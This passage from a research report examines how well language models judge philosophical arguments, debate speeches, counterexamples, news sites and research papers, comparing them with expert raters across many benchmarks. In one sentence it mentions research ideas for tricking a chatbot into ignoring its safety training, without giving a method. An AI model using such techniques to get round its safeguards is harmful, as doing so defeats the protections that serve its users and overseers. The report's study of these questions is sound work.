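The model wrongly ranks Q above P, so its penalty for that pair is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It ranks both P and Q above R, as the expert does, so those pairs add no penalty. Its error is the average over the three pairs, 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If it had swapped Q and R instead, its error would have been only 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, because the expert scored those two closer together. Ranking the critiques at random would get each pair wrong half the time, for an average error of (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 2 / 3, or about 0.23.

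Only the order of the model's marks matters, so a model that gave P, Q and R marks of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have no error. The researchers had good reason to ignore the level of the marks, because many models are poorly calibrated. On mean squared error, which does depend on the level, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3.

These are some of the 2025 results, from 856 pairs of critiques:

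| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random marks | 0.173 |

Random marking loses about half of the maximum possible loss, so the maximum was about 0.35, and GPT-5 lost 23 per cent of it. This means GPT-5 put the better critique first about 77 per cent of the time, when each pair is weighted by the gap between the expert's ratings. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, was hardly better than chance. The instructions for this test explained the overall mark in a paragraph but left out the rest of the rating guide, so some of the models' errors may come from not knowing the rules.

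Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it, and found that it helped slightly in six pairs, hurt slightly in three and changed nothing in one. The instructions told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning did some reasoning. The researchers guess that developers train extended reasoning mostly on maths and code, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

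The critics may be right to discount models' training on checkable tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before Anthropic offered extended reasoning, ranked critiques about as well as the later reasoning models GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. But if checkable tasks taught the models little about judging arguments, they must have learned most of what they know about it from text and human ratings. That would count against the transmission version of the claim, which holds that such material can't convey the skill.

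### How closely do the experts agree?

A ranking error of 0.080 means little until we know how well another expert would do. For that comparison, the researchers mostly used a different measure, which can't be compared with the ranking errors. Half of this measure is the gap between the model's overall mark and the expert's. The other half combines the gaps on the remaining dimensions, giving the most weight to the product of centrality and strength. If the expert found a critique too unclear to assess, only the overall and clarity marks count.

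The standard is the marks of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly everything. Caspar Oesterheld, a colleague, marked 209 of the same critiques, and his marks differed from Cooper's first marks by 0.139 on average. GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on those critiques. Two other colleagues, who marked 127 and 103 critiques, differed from Cooper by 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. GPT-5, the best model of mid-2025, was therefore about 30 to 50 per cent further from Cooper than a colleague was.

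The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people marked all of them, a fifth marked 43, and a sixth marked 23. They worked independently at first, then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements. The instructions were to change a mark only because of something about the argument, never just because other people disagreed. Each person's final marks were between 0.058 and 0.069 from the group's final average, compared with between 0.081 and 0.127 for their first marks and 0.169 for GPT-5's marks.

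This comparison favors the experts, because each of them contributed to the average and could argue for their own reading of a critique, while GPT-5 could do neither. The discussion showed that many of the experts' large disagreements came from reading a text differently. Others came from careless estimates of how much of a critique was true, and these were easy to fix. Cooper's first marks were 0.123 from the final average, but when she rechecked them before the meetings, the distance fell to 0.077. She could see the best judge models' marks while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than looking again did.

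Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the position is that lacking money does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique uses the example of two people without legs, one born that way and the other whose government had them removed at birth. Neither can walk, so according to the critique it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. They seem to have disagreed because the case struck them differently, not because anyone had overlooked something.

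### The 2026 index

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, and the scoring had changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 if the model's marks rise and fall exactly in line with the experts', and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Marking every argument too high by the same amount doesn't lower a model's score. GPT-5's 0.080 can't be converted into this score, so we can't tell from the two versions how much models improved.

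LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The researchers' test of consistency across related questions makes up 20 per cent, and 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory make up the other 20 per cent. Many of the decision theory questions are about situations where someone can predict what the model will do or where it deals with copies of itself. Epoch AI notes that guessing would get 40 per cent of these questions right, but the model Fable 5 gets 98 per cent. Since the LMCA ceiling is about 85, the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

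Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August, at 73.6. The index combines LMCA, which measures how well models judge arguments, with two other parts, so we can only work out a range for Opus 5's LMCA score. Full marks on the other two parts would contribute 40 points, leaving 33.6 to come from LMCA, which would take a score of 56. Opus 5's LMCA score must be higher than that, because Cooper and colleagues say that even the best models are well short of perfect consistency. They also say that the best LMCA scores are well below 85. A score in the sixties or low seventies seems likely.

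If each expert's mark is the right mark plus an error, and the experts' errors are independent and of similar size, then a perfect judge's correlation with one expert is the square root of the correlation between two experts. A ceiling of 0.85 would therefore mean that two experts correlate at about 0.72. On these assumptions, a model that scored 72 would agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, but would still be some way from perfect. This calculation is rough, and it treats any error the experts share as part of the right answer.

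Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. But williawa (2026) still sees conceptual reasoning as a relative weakness of current AI systems. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* argues that this weakness is a large part of what makes them safe, and that improving it on purpose would be a mistake.

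### Speeches and short arguments

LMCA has a few very careful raters. Models also agree fairly well with people on other tests, which used many raters with less training.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could stand in for human judges of debate speeches. It used 631 speeches that IBM had collected to test a debating program. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen experienced annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how good an opening speech it was for its side. The researchers took pairs of annotators who had rated many of the same speeches, replaced one with a model, and used a version of kappa to measure how well the model agreed with the other. Some models agreed with the remaining annotators as much as the people they replaced had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more.

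Qwen and the annotators agreed less on marks than on rankings. Qwen gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as the annotators did. But it gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Qwen may have been better at detecting that these speeches made little sense, or it may have marked them down for how they sounded, and we can't tell which from agreement figures. Strong judge models also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of the expert debaters. Here too, they may have been judging the arguments, or they may have favoured the way models write.

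*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 1,271 arguments about 20 topics. People recruited online had compared nearly 14,000 pairs, choosing which argument was more logical, more persuasive or more useful for resolving a disagreement. The researchers turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as a reward model.

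The best model, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.49 with the human choices. Its rankings correlated with the human ones at between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. Only one person compared each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. A kappa of 0.49 could be close to the best that any judge could get or far below it. The double marking in LMCA gives at least some idea of how much agreement is possible there.

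### A lenient judge of counterexamples

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates objects that you shouldn't return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models test definitions of 20 concepts this way, such as friend, weed and lying. One copy of a model attacked a definition, another repaired it, and the cycle repeated.

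The philosopher Drucker, the linguist Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy all judged the same 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average they accepted 32 per cent as valid, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60 per cent. Opus disagreed with 108 of their 300 judgements, and in 96 of these cases it accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected.

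Yet Opus looks as good as a human judge if one goes by kappa:

| Pair of judges | Average agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 0.27 |
| One person and Opus | 64% | 0.33 |

Two people agree slightly more often than a person and Opus do, but their kappa is lower because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each accept 32 per cent would agree by chance 0.32² + 0.68² = 56 per cent of the time. If one of them accepts 60 per cent instead, chance agreement falls to 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40 = 46 per cent, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher kappa. The ranking error and the LMCA correlation can also miss leniency, since neither depends on the general level of a model's marks. This doesn't matter for deciding which of two critiques is better, but deciding whether to give up a definition requires a judge with the right threshold for accepting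 a critique.

Opus may have been lenient because it was judging its own counterexamples. The experiment can't rule this out, because Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people judge counterexamples from other models. Still, Opus accepted only 69 per cent of its first counterexamples to each simple starting definition, and fewer than a third by the later rounds.

The people and Opus also wrote very differently about their verdicts. Opus nearly always quoted the relevant clause of the definition and suggested how to refine it. The people wrote things like "classic!" and "seems totally fine", and they said more often that they weren't sure. Anyone who chose judges by how well they wrote about their verdicts would have chosen Opus.

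In one case, the definition of a game required rules, and the counterexample was children's make-believe, which has none. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they said make-believe without rules is not a game. Opus accepted it, and said that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage all count make-believe as a game. Citing psychologists would earn no credit under LMCA's guide, but the appeal to ordinary usage seems reasonable, and Opus may well be right. The people disagreed so much (the kappas between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38) that a majority vote is weak evidence about any single case. But it is harder to believe that they were wrong in most of the other 92 cases.

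### One circle's taste?

The main objection to LMCA is that it depends on the judgment of so few people. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the 2026 version. Most of the other raters in 2025 had co-written the paper, and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. Oesterheld also wrote nearly all of the decision-theory questions in the index, and Cooper checked them, so 80 per cent of the index depends mainly on these two people. A high score might mean only that a model shares the taste of a small school of philosophers.

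In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why this is hard to rule out. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it takes an expert to recognise an expert. You can judge a mechanic by whether your car starts, but a cognitive island has no such test that outsiders can use, and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen argues that people there aren't helpless, but that those with poor judgement will tend to choose advisers with the same faults, whose advice then makes their judgement worse.

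A benchmark could have the same problem. The researchers judged themselves competent to mark philosophical arguments, and other people who find their marks sensible will use them as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, measures models against a single reference rater from LMCA. It uses only the human-written critiques, so a model can't gain by telling human prose from machine prose. A judge model trained on the marks would learn the raters' taste along with their skill.

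For some critiques in LMCA, though, an outsider can check the experts' judgments and will find that they are right. Anyone who knows a little logic can see that reporting Aunt Dahlia's belief is different from endorsing it. The rating guide also tells raters to verify mathematical claims where they can and to check facts where that is easy, and an outsider can repeat those checks.

The raters' discussions are also slight evidence against the crudest form of the objection, that people give high marks to critiques whose conclusions they like. Raters disagreed about the conclusion of one of the 52 critiques in the test, but after discussion they largely agreed about how strong the critique was. They would not have agreed if they had simply given higher marks to their own side, though a single critique can't show how often they judged strength separately from the conclusion.

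The raters could still have shared standards that other philosophers would reject. The guide states some of these standards. Raters read positions rather literally, and if a position could plausibly mean two things, the critique has to work mainly against the meaning least favorable to the critique. A historian of philosophy might find the literal reading shallow. In the case of the people without legs, the marks depended on how the example struck each reader, and Cooper and colleagues admit that such intuitions are closely tied to which conclusion a person accepts. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they add that other raters might have produced a different result.

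A simple test would be to have philosophers from other traditions mark the same 52 critiques with the same guide and no discussion. If their marks were about as far from the group's final average as GPT-5's were, much of GPT-5's shortfall in 2025 could have come from unfamiliarity with this circle rather than poor judgement. If their marks were as close as the original raters' were before their meetings, the objection would be much weaker.

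The models' performance is some evidence that the raters' judgments reflect more than one group's quirks. As far as anyone has reported, GPT-5 wasn't trained to imitate these raters, and its instructions were one paragraph long, yet it agreed with Cooper far more often than chance would predict. Newer and larger models also agreed with Cooper more, roughly in line with their results on general tests of ability. It would be strange if becoming more capable also happened to bring models closer to those quirks. A defender of the objection could reply that the models were trained on a lot of philosophy from the raters' tradition, including the books and blogs that many of the positions come from, so the models and the raters may have picked up the same taste from the same texts.

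## Do models weigh reasons or react to surface cues?

Agreement with experts doesn't show how a model reaches its verdicts. To study this, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, downloaded the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked six models whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard, a company whose journalists and editors rate news sites, had already labelled 1,188 of these sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

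The models flagged 85 to 97 per cent of the sites NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse with the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each rejected about a third. The models also wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that legitimate right-leaning journalism shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites. If so, the vocabulary was acting as a surface cue, though nobody tested whether changing the words would change the verdicts.

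In another test, the models saw only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So the models could do most of the task without reading anything the site had published.

Loru and colleagues then compared the models' criteria with people's. Fifty non-experts and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure with Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked ownership transparency (whether a site says who owns and funds it) among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

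Loru and colleagues conclude that models approximate judgement with statistical associations between words. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification".

### Whose criteria were they?

The agents' criteria differed from those of lay people, but not obviously from those of professionals. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the nine criteria NewsGuard uses to rate sites, one of which is whether a site discloses its ownership and financing. The lay participants paid more attention to tone and style, and their verdicts on the 27 sites that both groups could assess bore no real relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. If either group was reacting to surface cues, it seems more likely to have been the lay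 people.

Loru and colleagues acknowledge both facts. But when people and agents both ranked accuracy first, the researchers took this as a likely sign of deliberate reasoning in the people and a sign of learned associations in the agents. The rankings alone can't justify this distinction. They are also weak evidence of how either group reached its verdicts, because the agents chose their criteria before reading the site, and people don't always follow the criteria they name.

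The test with web addresses is more troubling, since nobody can verify a story from an address. Still, a site's reputation is real evidence about its accuracy. An editor asked about a familiar newspaper wouldn't need to read that day's homepage, and physicists ignored Weber's last paper for much the same reason. It is unclear, though, how the models learned these reputations. They may have been repeating what other people had written about the sites, possibly including published ratings. This would support the echo version of the critics' claim more than the surface-cue version.

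Rating a news site also differs from rating an argument. Much of what makes a site reliable, such as whether its past stories were true, isn't on its homepage, whereas an argument about free will is all in the text.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models the premises of well-known moral arguments and asked for the conclusion. Removing the encyclopedia passage that each argument came from barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew the arguments from training. That may be true, but a conclusion is supposed to follow from its premises, so a good reasoner wouldn't need the passage either. To tell whether a judge depends on cues or reasons, researchers have to change the wording or break the argument rather than remove the text.

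### Training a judge on expert marks

Researchers from the LMCA project have tried changing the wording. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' marks. The researchers asked it to rate each critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning first. They then averaged the digits, weighting each digit d by the probability p(d) that the model assigned to it, Σ d × p(d), rather than taking the single digit it would have printed. A model that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 gives a mark of 7. This method takes little compute and gives the same mark every time.

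For training, the researchers turned each expert mark into a target for all ten digits. If the expert's mark is y on the digit scale, the target for digit d is

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − y)² / 2σ²),

which is a bell curve centred on the expert's mark, with σ setting its width. Training then adjusts the model to reduce −Σ q(d) log p(d), a quantity that is smallest when the model's probabilities match the target. Training on the average alone would have let the model express a middling mark by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve also makes a near miss cost much less than a wild one, which is sensible because the experts themselves are unsure.

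The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, with 343 critiques for training in one of them. They adjusted only a small set of added weights. On critiques it had not seen, the trained model closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from bad critiques. These are the results from one test set for critiques that the expert had marked at 0.1 or below:

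| Who wrote the worthless critiques | Number | Average mark before training | Marked 0.9 or above before training | Marked 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model overrated almost everything in the table, giving even the worthless human critiques an average of 0.62. It may also have favored machine prose, which could explain the extra 0.1 it gave the model-written critiques, but not the rest of the overrating. The percentages come from only about 17 critiques by models and 4 by people.

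Even that tenth may come from how the dataset was made. Its model-written critiques, unlike the human ones, include some bad ones that its creators kept after judge models scored them highly. These would probably fool Qwen more often even if it had no preference for machine prose. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, because nobody selected the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

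The training could have worked for a bad reason too. Since most of the worthless critiques came from models, Qwen could have improved by learning to mark down anything that sounded like a model. The researchers tested this by rewriting the critiques. The trained model gave the rewritten versions almost the same marks as the originals, and it stayed ahead of the untrained model. (The untrained model's marks were also nearly unaffected by rewriting.)

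They also translated the critiques into Mandarin, with less clear results. In two of the five divisions of the data, the trained model did worse on the translations than the untrained one, perhaps because the researchers had stopped training too early. When they trained the model for four times as long on one division, its error fell from 0.098 before any training to 0.055 on the Mandarin critiques, and from 0.111 to 0.053 on the English ones.

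These checks show that Qwen hadn't merely memorised phrases from the training critiques, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it could still be relying on cues that survive rewriting and translation. A critique that gives a concrete example still gives one in Mandarin, and a short critique usually stays short. If critiques with examples tend to be better, a judge could do well by looking for examples without checking whether they work. The faithful archivist from the start of this report is an example that doesn't work, and rewording it wouldn't reveal whether a judge had wrongly accepted it. To find out, someone would have to take good critiques, break one step in each, and see whether the judge's marks fall.

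### Breaking the argument

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited 133 papers on AI and language processing in two ways. Some edits broke the reasoning, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a result that no experiment in the paper supported. Other edits left the reasoning alone and changed the spelling from American to British, switched active sentences to passive ones, or moved the tables. Twelve automatic reviewing systems then reviewed the original and altered papers.

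A good reviewer should be more critical when a paper's reasoning is broken and should hardly react to its spelling. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many review comments dealt with the soundness of the research, how positive the comments were, and what overall score the paper got. None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to superficial edits on any of these measures. Yet superficial edits greatly changed the content of the reviews. When a model compared the points in the reviews before and after such edits, the overlap ranged from 27 to 57 per cent across systems.

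This is the best evidence for the surface-cue version among the studies here, but it has weaknesses. The models date from the period of GPT-4.1 or earlier. No human referees reviewed the altered papers, so we don't know how many would have noticed the planted errors. The measures could also have missed some successes, because if a system replaced one complaint about soundness with a complaint about the planted error, the number of complaints and the score might both stay the same.

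*ProReviewer* (2026) checked directly whether reviews mentioned the planted errors, using 115 papers from the same collection. Its best system mentioned the error in 27 per cent of its reviews. This confirms that earlier systems could detect some faulty reasoning, but that rate is still poor for a referee.

Newer models that read papers in steps have done much better on a different set of planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) put errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of the errors when it reviewed a whole paper in response to a single prompt. It found 71.6 per cent when it used OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the University of Chicago that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. The system helped most with faulty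 reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8 to 68.4 per cent.

GPT-5.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so it was capable of finding many of the errors it missed with a single prompt. A model may fail to mention a flaw because it did not read carefully enough, rather than because it could not judge. However, a reviewer that objected to every sentence would also catch every error. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments on each stronger paper and 22 on each weaker one. Users of OpenAIReview complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicks.

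A forced choice between two versions avoids this problem. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and had a model plant one flaw in each design. The designs were about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed about 20 words. One kind of edit changed a second factor along with the one being tested, so that nobody could tell which had caused the result. Another let the method use test data that should have been withheld. To get credit, judges had to pick the sounder design both times when the pair was shown in each order, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

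Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent on the 1,858 pairs left after the researchers removed those that some of the models found easy. Human reviewers estimated that only about 86 per cent of the pairs were valid, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 90. The two texts in each pair differ so little in wording that Opus 5 can't have succeeded by preferring the longer or better-written one. It might have remembered some of the original papers, but one model that claimed to recall a paper misquoted it and chose the flawed design.

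The mistakes suggest that models rely on cues, but subtler ones than length or polish. One model identified an information leak to the method under test in a flawed design, but still chose the design because it disclosed the leak. Another chose a flawed design because it followed common practice. Openness and convention are surface cues in this report's sense because they often accompany good research, but neither makes a bad comparison sound. Rewording would not remove these cues, so a check like the one on the trained Qwen judge would not detect them.

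Ebadian and colleagues also found that the order of the two designs had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66 per cent of its individual choices, but it was right in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs. So for about 46 per cent of pairs, it chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. Its correct choices in these pairs were mostly not lucky guesses. Another model compared Opus 4.6's reasons with a description of the planted flaw, and judged that Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92 per cent of these cases.

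In roughly four pairs out of ten, Opus 4.6 explained what was wrong with a design and then preferred the same design when the order changed. Ebadian and colleagues quote one model that said leaving out failed runs "raises a red flag" when the designs came in one order, and praised the same choice when they came in the other. These reversals give some support to the view that models lack judgement, but a system that reacted only to surface cues should not be able to name the flaw so often. It is more accurate to say that Opus 4.6 could recognise a good reason but did not reliably base its choice on it.

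### Believable conclusions and valid inferences

A conclusion can seem true whether or not the argument for it works, so its believability is a particularly tempting cue. Consider two arguments from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

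The first is valid, meaning that its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, although whales don't walk. The second is invalid, although roses are flowers. (Swap "roses" for "mice" and the mistake is obvious.)

People find syllogisms hard to judge. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard. When conclusions were believable, participants accepted 92 per cent of arguments, whether valid or invalid. When conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46 per cent of valid arguments and 8 per cent of invalid ones. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability mostly makes people more willing to accept any argument. Across all the studies, it did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

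Models learned the same bias. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written syllogisms to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5, and believability swayed both. One measure of the bias's size is a judge's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. For the participants in 1983, the two accuracies were (92 + 92) / 2 = 92 per cent and (46 + 8) / 2 = 27 per cent, a difference of 65 points.

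Poddar and colleagues measured the same difference in 14 models, and Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give accuracies from which one can calculate it for others:

| Judge | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 1983 experiment | 92% | 27% | 65 |
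| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 99% | 64% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the arguments differed. Poddar and colleagues also counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which probably makes their differences look smaller. Even so, the best models in their study had almost no bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict 99 per cent of the time when nonsense words replaced the real ones, so it was not relying on familiar sentences. Small models still have trouble ignoring content, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that content strongly affects Qwen 3 4B.

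To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the long lists of numbers that models use to represent text as they process it. They averaged these numbers over arguments the model called valid, then subtracted the average for arguments it called invalid. This gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using single statements. In their two main models, these directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

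The similarity affects the models' judgments. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal numbers while it judged an invalid argument could make it call the argument valid. Models whose two directions were more alike also tended to have a stronger bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. With few exceptions to learn from, a model would get little training in telling validity from truth.

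If that is right, models have learned the wrong lesson from people's evaluations of arguments. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias in Qwen2.5-32B, even though the two directions stayed about as similar as before. Adjusting the model's internal numbers to separate validity from truth also reduced the bias, from 35 points to 7, without step-by-step reasoning.

Syllogisms are a narrow test, since there are only a few dozen possible pairs of premises and a program can check every answer. The results show that a model that learns from text need not confuse a true conclusion with a good argument, but they are weaker evidence about how models judge arguments on open questions. In philosophy, an absurd conclusion can be a good reason to doubt the premises, but it is a mistake to count it against the inference. Claude Opus 4 may have made a related mistake with Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.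 It overrated a weak critique, perhaps because the critique defended a popular view.

### Finding a flaw and saying what it is

An early study suggests that models are better at telling good answers from bad than at writing critiques of them. If they could only reproduce the talk of evaluation, the reverse should be true. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise answers, mainly summaries of short texts. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compares how well a model could tell better answers from worse ones with how well it could write a critique that pointed to an actual flaw. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into their critiques.

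One explanation is that the models noticed flaws but failed to mention them. *ProReviewer* found a clear case in which the system recorded some planted errors in its working log and then left them out of the final review. A human referee might also leave out a small problem, but these errors undermined a paper's results or conclusions.

The other explanation is that the model relies on a surface cue. A judge that prefers longer summaries will often be right if longer summaries tend to be better, but it can't report a flaw it never found. Tom, the invented rater who marked critiques by their polish, would have had the same difficulty. So when a model gives correct verdicts without good reasons, it may have knowledge it can't express, or it may not have detected the flaw at all.

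Tests that hold the wording almost constant make the second explanation less likely, because they give models few cues. In *Tampered ML*, the more capable models named the planted flaw in more than 86 per cent of the cases where they were right in only one order. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, named it in 76 per cent. Most of the correct choices therefore came with the correct reason, so neither explanation can account for much of the models' success. This doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice, since a model could choose first and find the flaw while defending its choice.

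Models may be able to weigh reasons without writing them down. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the untrained Qwen had a ranking error of 0.108 when it gave a mark at once and 0.100 when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 without extended thinking and 0.050 with full reasoning. Reasoning helped, but both models could make most of the distinctions without writing it out. People often judge this way too. The philosophers who judged Opus 4.5's counterexamples wrote little more than "classic!" beside some of them, but that doesn't mean they had no reasons.

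Conversely, models can produce good answers without being able to recognise them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, argue that a model's success in answering questions often hides an inability to tell valid reasoning from plausible errors. They gave models only the best-supported argument for each competing answer, so that a model couldn't side with the majority. Plausible misinformation easily misled the models on questions of fact. They had some ability to pick the better argument on reasoning tasks, but it broke down under pressure.

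## How do models judge when the answer is settled independently?

A model that can only reproduce expert opinion is no help where experts are wrong or have not yet given an opinion. In one blind comparison, ideas written by language models got higher ratings for novelty than expert researchers' ideas. This advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas, as Kanke (2026) recounts in *rTaste*. A model that had learned to reproduce the original ratings would also have favored the language models' ideas.

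A fair test needs questions whose answers don't depend on opinion, such as which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark, and the model must not have seen those answers in training. Few tests fully meet both conditions.

### Predicting neuroscience results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item has two versions of an abstract, with the same background and method but different findings, and only one is the original. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. The researchers didn't ask the models anything. They calculated how surprising each model found each version, and counted the less surprising one as its choice. The measure of surprise is perplexity,

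PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i),

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The models beat the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. Both the models and the people were right more often when they were confident.

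It is less clear what the models were good at. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy, since even Llama-2-7B, a small model, gets more than 80 per cent right after some training. Researchers also write abstracts when they already know the result, so the opening sentences may hint at it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order excelled at BrainBench too. Brain regions and effects that appear together in normal text also appear together in reversed text, so this finding doesn't mean the models were just lucky. But it suggests that a model can do well by knowing which things tend to occur together, without working out from a study's design what the study will find.

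A model that had read the original abstract in training would also assign it a higher probability for that reason alone. Using recent abstracts reduces this risk only for models trained before the abstracts were published, so a high score from a current model on the same items would be weak evidence that it can judge them.

### Which research idea will work?

Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, without any results, and asked which would work better. For example, the ideas might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. The right answer was the idea that had performed better on more benchmarks, out of at least three. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search older papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The system chose the better idea 77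 per cent of the time.

For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each topic.

| Who predicted | Right out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. The second row overstates how well the experts did, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones after seeing their scores, but it is still only two pairs behind the system. Random guessing would get 29 or more pairs right about 4 per cent of the time, so the human comparison is only suggestive. The result on the full test set is much firmer.

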